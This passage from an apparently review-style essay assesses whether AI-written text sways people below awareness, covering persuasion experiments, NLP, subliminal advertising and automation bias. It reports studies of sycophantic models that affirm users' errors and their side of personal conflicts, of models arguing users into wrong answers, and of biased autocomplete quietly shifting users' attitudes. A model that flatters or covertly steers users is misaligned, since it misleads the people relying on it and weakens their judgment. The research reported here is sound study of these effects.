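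People's prior knowledge protected them. This agrees with the experiments on repeated statements, where knowledge reduced the effect of familiarity without removing it. Like the conspiracy experiments, the quiz suggests that scrutiny fails when people don't know enough. The participants had a financial reason to be careful, but the researchers had forbidden them to search the web, which is how many people would check an answer.

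Changes in people's responses from question to question give more direct evidence of vigilance. Claude's lead over human persuaders began at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point per question. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers, which people followed 1.6 points less often with each question. When participants stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments for the wrong one, they followed Claude less afterwards, 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. Resisting a human persuader in the same way made no difference to how often participants followed that persuader afterwards.

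Participants in the quiz noticed some of the errors and lowered their trust in the source, as Kubsch would expect of people who find that a confident speaker was wrong. People with no defence against fluent text would not have done this. However, the quiz gave participants more chances to catch errors than ordinary use does, because the persuaders argued for the wrong answer about half the time and many people knew enough about the questions to notice. These analyses were also exploratory, and people who catch errors may differ in other ways from those who don't.

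### Whether sounding certain explains it

Liu and colleagues suspected that Claude's confident language gave it an advantage over human persuaders. They counted "maximizers", words such as "absolutely", "completely" and "definitely" that express the highest degree of something. Claude used more of these than the humans did, and people were more likely to follow persuaders who used more of them. Of the features they measured, including length, hedging and emotional tone, only maximizers clearly accounted for part of Claude's advantage.

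Maximizers accounted for only about 1.4 points of a lead of roughly eight. The researchers did not vary the words experimentally, so maximizers may have appeared alongside something else that people found convincing. Claude wrote about 70 words per chat while the human persuaders wrote 14, which left the humans little room to give reasons. DeepSeek used even more maximizers than Claude but was less persuasive.

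Hackenburg and colleagues did not find this pattern in the later contests with experts, where such words did not explain the models' lead. A confident tone may matter more when someone has to choose between two answers after a few lines of chat than in a 14-minute discussion of policy. On present evidence, it explains little of models' influence. Even if it explained more, that would not show that readers had stopped thinking, because sounding sure is often some evidence of being right.

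### Arguing back

Unlike the experiments above, those Tomaino (2026) describes in *From People to Prompts* looked at how much people argue. Tomaino and a co-author, Jung, had participants discuss a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some participants believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to argue against the participant's opening position. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

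Tomaino traces this to what people believe about machines. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many described it as unable to hold a real opinion or as having a position fixed in advance. People often raise objections because they want to win over a person who disagrees with them. They saw little point in trying to persuade a chatbot, so they produced fewer objections, which left them more open to the opposite view.

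Of the work on this question, Tomaino's experiments come closest to showing that people scrutinise AI less. Fluency can't explain why people argued more under one label than the other, because the same model wrote the replies under both. The effect would presumably also occur with a clumsy chatbot, as long as people thought its position was fixed.

It is less clear that the participants' judgment suffered. People argue partly to test a claim and partly to defend themselves, and someone who isn't trying to win may listen more fairly. There is also no right answer about when to exercise, so nobody can say that those who changed their minds were worse off. Some participants may have had objections they didn't bother to type. A stronger test would measure whether people are slower to reject an obviously bad argument from the model when they think it comes from a machine.

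Experiments at Stanford suggest another reason why people resist AI less. In Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, the psychologist Zakary Tormala says that people tend to dismiss a political opponent as uninformed, biased and out to win. They see AI as better informed, more objective and less intent on persuading them, so they are more willing to hear the opposing side from it. On this account, people do assess the source, as vigilance requires, but they may misjudge it, for example when a model has been instructed to persuade them as a campaigner would.

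The label does not always matter. Esther Boissin, who led the earlier experiment in which models debunked conspiracy theories under different labels, says in PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that the conversations worked equally well when participants thought the messages came from a human expert. She concludes that participants were responding to the content. The two findings may be compatible, because people may expect an expert to be as hard to win over as a chatbot, but a fellow participant with a view on morning exercise to be easier. People may also argue less from habit about exercise than about a theory they have defended before.

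### Suggestions that make no argument

Writing assistants can shift people's opinions just by suggesting what to write. In an early study, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked participants to write about whether social media is good for society while a model suggested how to continue their text. The suggestions favoured social media for some participants and criticised it for others. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, while opinion was evenly balanced among people who had written without an opinionated assistant. The critical assistant shifted opinion the other way by 0.19 standard deviations, which would be about five points on a 100-point scale if the standard deviation were 25 points.

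Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others then ran two more experiments, in which a total of 2,582 people wrote about societal issues with a biased autocomplete tool. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in Science Advances in March 2026, reports that participants' attitudes moved towards the AI's position. According to Scientific American, attitudes shifted even among participants who used none of the suggested text. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, reports that most participants were unaware of what had happened.

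This is the closest the research comes to showing influence below awareness. People drafting a paragraph are thinking about what to write next, and a half-finished sentence in grey type doesn't look like a claim somebody wants them to believe. The stance of trust that Sperber and colleagues describe depends on people noticing when something is off. Participants had little to notice here, because each suggestion was only a few words long and the bias lay in the pattern across suggestions.

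These experiments don't show that fluency changed people's minds. The suggestions may have worked at least partly by bringing some reasons to mind more readily than others, and badly phrased suggestions might do the same. Participants' unawareness of the influence doesn't prove that they failed to scrutinise the suggestions, because people are often poor at saying what changed their minds, even when they have thought about the subject. Scrutiny was probably low, but because of the task rather than the smooth prose. The shift that Jakesch and colleagues found was also small compared with the effects of a conversation full of facts.

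### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophantic responses are what people already want to hear. Researchers have used the word "sycophancy" for several behaviours. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreeing with factual errors, approving of what users did in personal conflicts, supporting their political views and failing to question how they describe a situation. Researchers can look up the correct answer only for factual errors.

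*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports two preregistered experiments on personal conflicts, with 1,604 participants. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model for eight rounds. Those whose model took their side became less willing to repair the relationship than those whose model didn't. They also trusted the model more and thought its answers were better.

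Ignorance can't easily explain this, because the participants knew far more about the quarrel than the model, which had only their account of it. They were in a good position to see that its approval meant little, but it still affected them. They seem not to have scrutinised it, and the theory of vigilance suggests why. People check a claim against what they already believe, and being told they were right doesn't contradict those beliefs. The writing was presumably just as fluent when the model disagreed, so the effect came from the agreement and the users' own wishes. Schwartz badly wanted his cases to exist, and he may have trusted them for a similar reason.

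Flattery from a model may influence people even when they notice it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people who had read a warning thought differently of the model, but were just as convinced that they were in the right and no more willing to make peace. People can evidently change their opinion of a source without re-examining what it has told them.

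User ratings show a similar pattern. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared a model's ordinary behaviour with versions instructed to be objective or sycophantic. On a test in which users press the model to accept common misconceptions, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the most sycophantic one 8.7%. Yet people who used the models for everyday tasks found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. This does not necessarily mean they preferred wrong answers, because accuracy was measured in a separate test and the everyday tasks may have given them few chances to notice the difference. They could see, however, that the objective version disagreed with them more. It also led people to add more to their writing than a mildly sycophantic version did, although the finished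 texts were no better.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested how talking to a measurably sycophantic model affected people's choices. People chose more accurately where there was a right answer, and they became more confident in their choices. Different people's choices also became more similar, whereas an echo chamber should have driven them apart. Making the model more sycophantic weakened this convergence, so the flattery did have some influence. The rise in accuracy could mean that people were thinking harder or that they were just deferring to a model that was usually right. The paper acknowledges that flattery might do more harm on questions tied to people's identity, such as politics, where users have more reason to want a particular answer.

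## Neuro-linguistic programming and other older persuasion techniques

Claims that skilful wording can get past people's judgment are much older than chatbots. A well-known modern version is neuro-linguistic programming, a system of communication and therapy techniques. Richard Bandler, a psychology student, and John Grinder, a linguist, began to publish it in California in 1975. They had studied three admired therapists, Fritz Perls, Virginia Satir and the hypnotist Milton Erickson, and thought they had found the patterns of speech and behaviour behind the therapists' success. They said anyone could learn these patterns. They soon gave up academic writing for seminars, including a ten-day workshop for which 150 students paid $1,000 each. Salespeople, managers and negotiators later took up the techniques.

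Passmore and Rowson (2019), in *Neuro-linguistic-programming*, point out that Bandler and Grinder presented their ideas as scientific fact without testing them first. Their review is deliberately one-sided because a coaching psychology journal had invited them to argue against the method. But other researchers have since run many of the missing tests.

### What Bandler and Grinder claimed

Bandler and Grinder held that each person thinks mainly in one sense, which they called the preferred representational system. Someone who says "I see what you mean" supposedly thinks in pictures, and someone who says "I hear what you're saying" supposedly thinks in sounds. In their theory, a speaker who uses words from the listener's preferred sense should communicate better and be more persuasive. An estate agent, for example, would describe the view to a visual buyer and the quiet street to an auditory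 one.

Eye movements were supposed to reveal the same thing. According to the theory, right-handed people look up and to their left when they remember an image, up and to their right when they imagine one, sideways for sounds, and down for feelings or inner speech.

"Matching" means copying another person's posture, gestures, pace of speech and choice of words to create rapport. *Neurolinguistic programming* (1984), an article for Canadian family doctors, lists rapport through matching as the first of five steps in an effective session. In "pacing and leading", the practitioner makes statements that are already true for the listener, then adds a new one. A hypnotist might say "you are sitting in that chair, and you can hear my voice", then add "and you are starting to relax". A listener who has silently agreed with the first two statements is supposed to go along with the third.

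"Anchoring" means pairing a touch, sight or sound with an emotion, so that repeating the cue later brings the emotion back. Psychologists use the same word for an unrelated effect, in which an arbitrary number influences people's estimates.

The last technique is a style of speech modelled on Erickson's, which Bandler and Grinder called "artfully vague". A practitioner might say, "You may notice a certain change, and you can wonder how soon it will come." The sentence presupposes that some change will come but doesn't specify it, so listeners supply their own meaning. Practitioners use such phrasing to induce a trance and make indirect suggestions.

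Matching, anchoring and vague phrasing would be influence below awareness if they changed what people believed or did without their noticing the technique. Practitioners use preferred senses and eye movements to read people, and this would be such influence only if a speaker then chose words that persuaded a listener who did not notice. Much of the therapy would not qualify, because a client who agrees to replay a frightening memory as if it were a film knows what she is doing and why.

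Of these techniques, Erickson's phrasing most resembles what is claimed about fluent AI text, since in both cases the wording is supposed to keep people from objecting. The theory of epistemic vigilance makes this idea somewhat plausible, because a sentence that asserts almost nothing can't contradict what people believe. But for the same reason, it can't convince them of much in particular.

### Tests of the theory

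In the early 1980s, counselling researchers tested whether people have a preferred sense and whether therapists help clients by matching it. Passmore and Rowson report that Christopher Sharpley reviewed 15 such studies and found little support. He also doubted that therapists could reliably identify a client's preferred sense.

Eric Einspruch and Bruce Forman replied in 1985 that all 39 of the studies they examined were flawed. They complained most often that the researchers had no training in the method or had not followed its procedures. Sharpley extended his review to 44 papers in 1987, and only six supported the method. He asked in the article's title whether the problem was "nonsupportive data or an untestable theory".

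Einspruch and Forman reasonably argued that a technique may fail when the person using it can't perform it. This argument is weaker for the preferred sense, which is supposed to be a fact about how people think, not a skill of the practitioner. If only trained practitioners can detect it, its defenders could run the experiment with them. Einspruch and Forman gave reasons to discount the unfavourable studies, but they didn't provide any evidence for the claim.

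The US Army asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to assess techniques for improving human performance. The council's committee reported in 1988 that there was little or no evidence for the assumptions of neuro-linguistic programming or for its effectiveness in influencing people.

The psychologist Tomasz Witkowski counted results from a broader set of studies in *Thirty-Five Years of Research on Neuro-Linguistic Programming* (2010). From a database of 315 articles on the method, he selected 63 from recognised journals, 33 of which reported tests of its claims. Six of these (18.2%) supported the method, 18 (54.5%) did not, and nine (27.3%) were unclear. He also judged the unsupportive studies better designed. A defender of the method objected that Witkowski had not disclosed that he co-owned a training company with a different approach.

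Six successes out of 33 are more than chance alone should produce. If the techniques did nothing and each study ran one test with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, we would expect one or two. But studies that find an effect are easier to publish, and many studies run several tests, both of which can inflate the count. Counting studies is also crude because it gives a trial with 20 people as much weight as one with 200. The count shows that decades of research failed to find the reliable, powerful effects that Bandler and Grinder had advertised, though it doesn't prove that every technique is useless.

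### Eye movements

Many NLP practitioners came to teach that people who look up to their right are lying. *The Eyes Don't Have It* (Wiseman, Watt and colleagues, 2012) tested this in three studies. The first filmed 32 right-handed people, each telling the truth in one interview and lying in another about what they had done with a mobile phone. They glanced up to their right about 2.8 times a minute when lying and 2.6 times when telling the truth, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

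The researchers then showed 32 of these interviews to 50 other people and told 21 of them about the supposed pattern. Those 21 judged an average of 16.3 interviews correctly, compared with 16.6 for the others. Guessing would have averaged 16. Finally, the researchers examined 52 televised appeals for missing relatives. Strong evidence, such as possession of the murder weapon, later indicated that half of the speakers had been lying. The liars glanced up to their right as often as the honest speakers did.

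These results count more against a popular belief than against the original theory because, as Wiseman and colleagues acknowledge, Bandler and Grinder did not equate imagined scenes with lies. *Eye movements in response to different cognitive activities measured by eyetracking* (Marconi, Do Carmo Blanco and colleagues, 2023) tested the original version by recording the gaze of 31 people as they thought about questions such as what colour their shoes had been the day before. Questions that needed thought produced more eye movement than easy ones, and the direction varied with the type of question, but not as the theory predicts. The researchers had to discard 40% of their data, often because participants looked away from the centre of the screen too early, so the pattern they found needs confirmation.

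### Results in therapy

The evidence is less one-sided for therapy. Sturt and colleagues (2012) looked for experiments on health problems such as anxiety, weight and drug use, partly because British health service organisations had reported spending about £800,000 on the method over three years. They found ten studies, five of them randomised trials with between 22 and 106 people. Four of the trials found no significant difference. In the fifth, the neuro-linguistic programming group did better, but the comparison group was on a waiting list. They concluded that there was little evidence of benefit, and attributed this to a shortage of good research rather than solid evidence that the method fails.

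Zaharia, Reiner and Schütz (2015) reached a more favourable result in *Evidence-Based Neuro Linguistic Psychotherapy*. They pooled 12 studies with 658 people and found an average improvement of about half a standard deviation (0.54 in the abstract, 0.51 in the main text), which would be a moderate benefit. They concluded that the therapy can "hold its ground" against other therapies.

Several facts cast doubt on this estimate. The paper lists only six of the 12 studies as randomised, and three of those found no benefit. In half of the 12 studies, the therapist was also an author. Two of the three reviewers worked at centres that train people in the method, and one of them, Schütz, had co-written two of the included studies. Zaharia and colleagues themselves write that there is too little data to recommend the therapy strongly for some problems.

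A favourable review of the method in education has similar weaknesses. Passmore and Rowson note that it covered 111 studies and that most of the published work was positive, but few of the final papers came from peer-reviewed journals. *The Prevalence of Pseudoscientific Ideas and Neuromyths Among Sports Coaches* criticises the same review for lacking explicit rules about which studies to include.

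Even if neuro-linguistic programming were well established as helping patients, that would not be evidence of hidden influence. People who seek treatment want to change, and they may improve because someone pays attention to them or because they expect to. Comparing them with people on a waiting list can't separate these effects from those of the techniques. Some of the techniques, such as having people with phobias imagine what they fear, also resemble established therapies. To test for hidden influence, researchers would need to change only the wording and measure whether people came to believe something they had no wish to believe.

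### What has independent support

Mimicry is the best-supported part of neuro-linguistic programming, though most of the evidence comes from social psychologists who were not testing the system. In 1999, Tanya Chartrand and John Bargh reported that people often copy one another's postures and mannerisms without noticing, and that they like a stranger somewhat more if the stranger subtly copies them. Rick van Baaren and colleagues found in 2003 that waitresses got bigger tips when they repeated customers' orders word for word than when they paraphrased them. Mimicry may not be the only reason for the bigger tips, because repeating an order also shows the customer that the waitress got it right.

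Later results are mixed. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Bailenson and Nick Yee, people found a computer-generated speaker more persuasive when it copied their head movements after a short delay. Joanna Hale and Antonia Hamilton tested mimicry by virtual characters in 2016. Mimicry increased rapport in their first study but had no effect on rapport or trust in their second, which they had preregistered.

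Matching someone's language may also do less than matching their movements. Researchers measure language matching by how similarly two people use small words such as pronouns and articles. In three experiments by Kate Niederhoffer and James Pennebaker, closer matching was not linked to better ratings of the conversation. One reason may be that people who are arguing can also match each other closely. In a study of couples, closer matching was linked to more positive emotion when partners discussed one person's private worries, but to less when they discussed a problem in the relationship.

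Anchoring is based partly on conditioning, which is a real effect. People come to like a neutral object more after repeatedly seeing it paired with something pleasant. But this effect is much stronger among people who notice the pairing, so it is a poor example of influence below awareness.

Wording can also affect choices in ways that people don't notice. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. When one programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble. When the same outcome was described as 400 deaths, only 22% chose it. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could compare the wordings. The failure of neuro-linguistic programming is therefore not evidence that wording has no hidden effects. But the effect Tversky and Kahneman found is limited to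 changing which side of a known fact people attend to. It doesn't make them believe a new fact, and explaining it requires no theory of preferred senses or hypnotic speech.

### Subliminal advertising and microtargeting

Another famous case of hidden persuasion was a fabrication. In 1957, the market researcher James Vicary claimed he had flashed messages about popcorn and Coca-Cola on a cinema screen in New Jersey, too briefly for anyone to notice. He said popcorn sales had risen by more than half and Coca-Cola sales by about 18%. The claim alarmed the public. Vicary never produced proper data, and in 1962 he admitted the study had been a gimmick.

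Later experiments found much weaker effects that depend on what people already want. In 2006, Johan Karremans and colleagues flashed the name of an iced tea brand too quickly for people to read. This made people more likely to choose the drink, but mainly if they were thirsty.

People can also be sure that a hidden message has worked when it hasn't, so feeling influenced is poor evidence of having been influenced. Anthony Greenwald and colleagues gave people self-help tapes with supposedly subliminal messages for improving either memory or self-esteem, and switched the labels on some of them. The messages had no effect, but many people believed they had improved in whatever the label promised.

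Psychological microtargeting means tailoring messages to people's personalities, often inferred from their online behaviour. It became notorious in 2018, when journalists reported that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used data from millions of Facebook profiles in political campaigns. The company boasted about its methods, but its boasts were not evidence that the methods worked.

The best-known experiments on the technique are by Sandra Matz and colleagues, whose advertisements reached about 3.5 million people. They reported in 2017 that advertisements matched to people's extraversion or openness produced up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or untailored ones. But Dean Eckles and colleagues pointed out that Facebook's system chose who saw each advertisement instead of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

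Ben Tappin and colleagues ran randomised tests of political messages in 2023 and found that targeting helped on one of two issues. Matching a message to a single characteristic, such as party, worked as well as matching it to several. Personal information added very little in the British experiments with language models. Choosing a message that suits an audience can help, but there is little sign that a detailed psychological profile makes a persuader much more effective.

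### The comparison with language models

Some people claim that language models, like neuro-linguistic programming, can use wording to influence people without their noticing. Reviews of neuro-linguistic programming cast doubt on whether its distinctive techniques change people's beliefs at all. Large controlled trials have shown that language models do change beliefs, but researchers disagree about why.

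Those trials suggest that models persuade more through content than through special phrasing. Models persuaded people better when told to supply facts than when told to begin with sympathetic listening, the tested strategy closest to pacing and leading. Liu and colleagues also considered whether models were persuasive because their complex wording signalled expertise, but found that this did not fully explain the models' advantage over people. The most persuasive models made dozens of specific claims, nearly the opposite of Erickson's approach, which was to avoid specific claims.

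A model could still use the older techniques, and matching a user's style would be easy because it can analyse every word the user types. Brandt and Wang (2025), in *The Adaptation Paradox*, had 162 Americans chat for ten minutes with a companion chatbot. One version kept a steady, friendly style. The other analysed the user's last five messages and adjusted its tone to suit, for instance by becoming more casual. Participants found the steady version more satisfying and more personal, and thought it adapted to them more.

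This is weak evidence that matching fails, because the two versions matched users' language about equally well on average, although the adaptive one kept it up better as the conversation went on. Brandt and Wang suspect that the changes in tone made the chatbot seem inconsistent. They didn't measure whether users changed their minds.

Buckley McMahon's bachelor's thesis, *Why Are You Arguing With Me?* (2026), measured persuasion by having 20 people debate six topics with chatbots that took the opposite side. The chatbot imitated the participant's style in half of the debates and wrote as differently as possible in the other half. It reused about twice as many of the participant's words when imitating them. Opinions moved towards the chatbot's side by an average of 5.7 points when it imitated the participant and 7.2 points when it didn't. The difference could easily be due to chance, and with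 so few people, the study could have missed a substantial effect in either direction.

The two chatbots also differed in more than style. The imitating one had to repeat the participant's words, which left it less freedom to make new points, while the other could play an analyst who stuck to evidence. Participants understood the imitating chatbot's arguments better and found its conversations less demanding. It was no more persuasive, though it should have been if ease of processing were a strong cause of persuasion. Buckley McMahon suggests that the other chatbot's complex language may have made it sound like an expert.

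Models may also build rapport without being told to. *I understand your perspective* (2026) reports that all three models it examined consistently expressed trust in the people they addressed. Crowdworkers preferred the models' arguments to human arguments that had changed someone's opinion. This looks a little like pacing and leading, since the model appears to side with the reader before arguing. But the models' arguments also conveyed knowledge differently from the human ones, so the preference can't be attributed to rapport, and readers can prefer an argument without being convinced by it.

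None of the eight strategies in the British experiments used Erickson's vague phrasing, so those results don't show what would happen if a model did. Researchers could test this by comparing three versions of a model's argument, one with facts in plain language, one with the same facts in Ericksonian language, and one with Ericksonian language but no facts. If Bandler and Grinder were right, the version without facts should still change people's minds. GPT-4 didn't reduce conspiracy beliefs when it gave no counterevidence, which gives little reason to expect this.

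## Automation bias and reliance on AI answers

Research on automation is a better-supported precedent for chatbots' influence than neuro-linguistic programming is. Since the 1990s, psychologists have found that people who receive automated advice sometimes stop checking their instruments, even when the advice is only a warning or a short instruction.

### Errors of omission and commission

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka did much of the early work on automation bias. They and their colleagues defined it as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software). It leads to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and errors of commission, when people follow the machine's wrong advice, either without looking at other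 evidence or despite evidence against it.

In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported that professional pilots in a flight simulator missed problems the automation didn't flag and also followed the automation when it was wrong. When explaining their decisions, some pilots remembered warning signs that they would have expected to see but that never appeared. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no clear effect, but those who felt accountable regardless of whether the researchers had made them so checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

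*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students kept a symbol on a moving target while watching some gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that told them when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. These students knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were. Of the 100 events, the aid missed six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid responded to only 59% of the events it missed, while students without it responded to 97%. Those with the aid also followed about 65% of its wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen.

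Even so, students with the aid did better overall, getting 88.7 events right compared with 83.7 for those without it. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events where the aid worked and about six fewer right on the 12 where it failed. They also underestimated the aid, thinking it caught about 81% of events when it actually caught 94%. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors.

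Wrong advice can also mislead experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. These gaps include the help from right suggestions as well as the harm from wrong ones, because the comparison is not with radiologists working alone. Polished prose can't explain why the radiologists followed the advice, since each suggestion was only a category on a standard scale.

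Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed 74 studies of automation bias in 2012, many of them about medical decision aids. In the studies whose results they could pool, wrong advice made a wrong decision about 26% more likely. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in 2010 that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals. They attributed it largely to how people divide their attention. In their account, people with several tasks attend less to the one the machine seems to be handling.

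### How asking a chatbot differs

A cockpit aid issues alerts while the pilot is busy with something else, whereas people usually stop what they are doing to ask a chatbot a question. Chatbot users can still make errors of omission, for example by assuming a contract is sound because the chatbot found no problems. But most experiments with chatbots study errors of commission, in which people adopt a wrong answer.

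When people choose whether to ask a chatbot, the effect of its advice is harder to measure. Some people ask because they are stuck and have the most to gain, while others ask because they trust chatbots too much. Comparing people who asked with people who didn't mixes these differences with the effect of the advice. A fairer test randomly gives some people access to a chatbot and compares everyone who had access with everyone who didn't.

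Skitka's students could compare an instruction with a gauge they knew to be accurate, but chatbot users often have little to check an answer against except their own knowledge and the written explanation that comes with it. That explanation may expose a bad step in the reasoning, or it may just reassure people, as the longer explanations did in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent language makes automation bias more likely, but reports that none of the studies it covers tested this directly.

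People can also hand over more of their thinking to a chatbot than to older tools. Someone using a calculator offloads the arithmetic but still decides what to calculate and what the result means. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) argues that generative AI can take over that reasoning too. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), people are more willing to let AI judge or decide for them when it seems to have human-like abilities. The paper considers whether they then rely on a system for more than it has shown it can do.

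### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, built a theory around this difference. Their Tri-System Theory keeps the fast (System 1) and slow (System 2) thinking of dual-process accounts and adds System 3, the external, artificial reasoning that people consult. In cognitive offloading, people delegate part of a problem but use System 2 to judge the result. In cognitive surrender, they adopt the AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny. An AI can also make people think harder, for instance by contradicting what they expected. Shaw and Nave think surrender can be rational, because deferring to a better system can be the best choice.

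In three experiments, participants solved seven puzzles with tempting wrong answers, like the bat-and-ball problem. Some could consult GPT-4o as often as they liked and were free to ignore its answers. Hidden instructions made the model give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation each time.

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, a third of the 359 participants worked without AI and solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to AI solved 71.0% when it was right, about 25 points higher, and 31.5% when it was wrong, about 14 points lower. They consulted the AI on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

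Access to the AI also raised participants' confidence to 77 out of 100, compared with 65 among those working alone. Average accuracy rose only about half as much, from about 46% to 51%, because the AI was wrong about half the time. Participants who happened to get more wrong answers from the AI were not clearly less confident.

The second experiment tested time pressure on 485 people. Half had 30 seconds for each puzzle, and everyone did one puzzle without AI. On that puzzle, the time limit reduced accuracy from 47% to 33%. Among participants who consulted the AI at least twice, those with the time limit solved 71% of the puzzles when the AI was right and 12% when it was wrong. Those without the limit solved 80% and 20%, respectively.

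Time pressure did not make people consult the AI more, and they followed its wrong answers about as often with a time limit (72%) as without one (75%). When Shaw and Nave combined their experiments, they found that time pressure increased surrender relative to offloading. But they counted a response as offloading only if the participant rejected the AI's wrong answer and then solved the puzzle, which would have excluded someone who saw the error but ran out of time. Such failed attempts became more common under time pressure.

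In the third experiment, with 450 people, half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group, and followed its right answers slightly more often. People can therefore scrutinize an AI's answers more when they have a reason to, though these participants still followed more than half of the wrong ones. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, which would have shown participants that the AI was often wrong.

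Across all 1,372 participants, including a small extra online sample, wrong AI answers hurt performance more among people who trusted AI more. They hurt it less among people who scored higher on a short reasoning test or on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. The effect of need for cognition was modest. In the first experiment, people who scored high on it consulted the AI less, but when they did consult it, they were not clearly better at rejecting its errors.

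When people consulted an AI that was wrong, Shaw and Nave classified 73% of their responses as surrender. This almost certainly overstates how often people abandoned their own judgment. The AI's wrong answers were the same ones that tempt people who work alone, so many participants may have reached the wrong answer first and then found that the AI agreed. In the first experiment, people consulted the AI and followed its answer on about 42 of every 100 puzzles it got wrong. Yet they made only about 14 more errors per 100 puzzles than people without AI, so they would probably have gotten about two-thirds of those 42 wrong anyway.

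The measure also can't distinguish people who didn't check from people who checked and missed the error. Epistemic vigilance would help little here, because a wrong answer that matches the reader's intuition doesn't conflict with the reader's beliefs. Fewer people might have accepted the AI's wrong answers if those answers hadn't been tempting.

Shaw and Nave suggest that fluent, confident answers lower people's scrutiny, but they didn't test this by showing some participants the same wrong answers in clumsy prose or without an explanation. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, note that the experiments also didn't test whether human-like cues cause surrender. The experiments didn't compare AI with a human adviser or a printed answer sheet, so we don't know whether AI differs enough from other sources of advice to need a third system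 in the theory.

### When it pays to rely on an AI

Following wrong advice can be reasonable, because people don't know in advance which advice is wrong. In round figures from the first experiment, people solved 46% of the puzzles alone, 71% with access to an AI that was right and 31% with access to one that was wrong. If the AI is right with probability *p*, access improves accuracy when

71*p* + 31(1 − *p*) > 46,

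*p* > 15 / 40 = 0.375.

So access to the AI helps once it is right more than 37.5% of the time (36% with the unrounded figures). The AI in the experiment was right about half the time, so access to it helped. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, the same people would be expected to solve 69% of the puzzles.

The threshold depends on how well people do alone. The third experiment allows the same calculation for people with and without rewards and feedback:

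| Group in Shaw and Nave's experiments | Accuracy alone | AI right | AI wrong | How often the AI must be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

Rewards and feedback improved accuracy in every column, but most when people worked alone, so an AI that was right half the time no longer helped people who got rewards and feedback. The third experiment's thresholds are rough because its accuracy figures for people working alone come from one puzzle per person.

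The thresholds also suggest that people relied on the AI somewhat selectively. If a person copied the AI's answers on randomly chosen puzzles, she would gain only if the AI was right more often than she was, so her threshold would equal her accuracy without the AI. In all three rows, the actual threshold is about ten points lower. Participants must have turned to the AI more on puzzles they would otherwise have gotten wrong, or rejected some of its errors, or both.

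This calculation justifies consulting an AI, but not ignoring errors one could detect. The 37.5% threshold is an average over many questions, and a person who has just read an answer can also use what it says. If the AI answers that the ball costs 10 cents, the bat must cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20, not the $1.10 given in the problem, so the answer is wrong however good the AI's record. Skitka's students were likewise better off with the aid, but had no good reason to follow it when a gauge they knew to be accurate contradicted it.

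We can estimate how much the missed errors lowered scores. If participants in the first experiment had done as well with a wrong AI as they did alone, they would have averaged (71 + 46) / 2 = 58.5% with an AI that was right half the time, instead of 51%, a gain of 7.5 points. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, the gain would be only 0.05 × 15 = 0.75 points. Checking the AI's answers for a gain that small may not be worth the effort when solving a puzzle, but it would be when writing a prescription.

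Participants also had some reason to trust the AI more than its accuracy in the study justified. GPT-4o usually solves well-known puzzles like these, and the researchers hadn't told participants that they had made it fail so often. Feedback gave the rewarded group some evidence about this particular AI, and that group rejected its errors about twice as often. People who were deferring sensibly would change in that way, though perhaps by more.

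### Doctors given flawed advice

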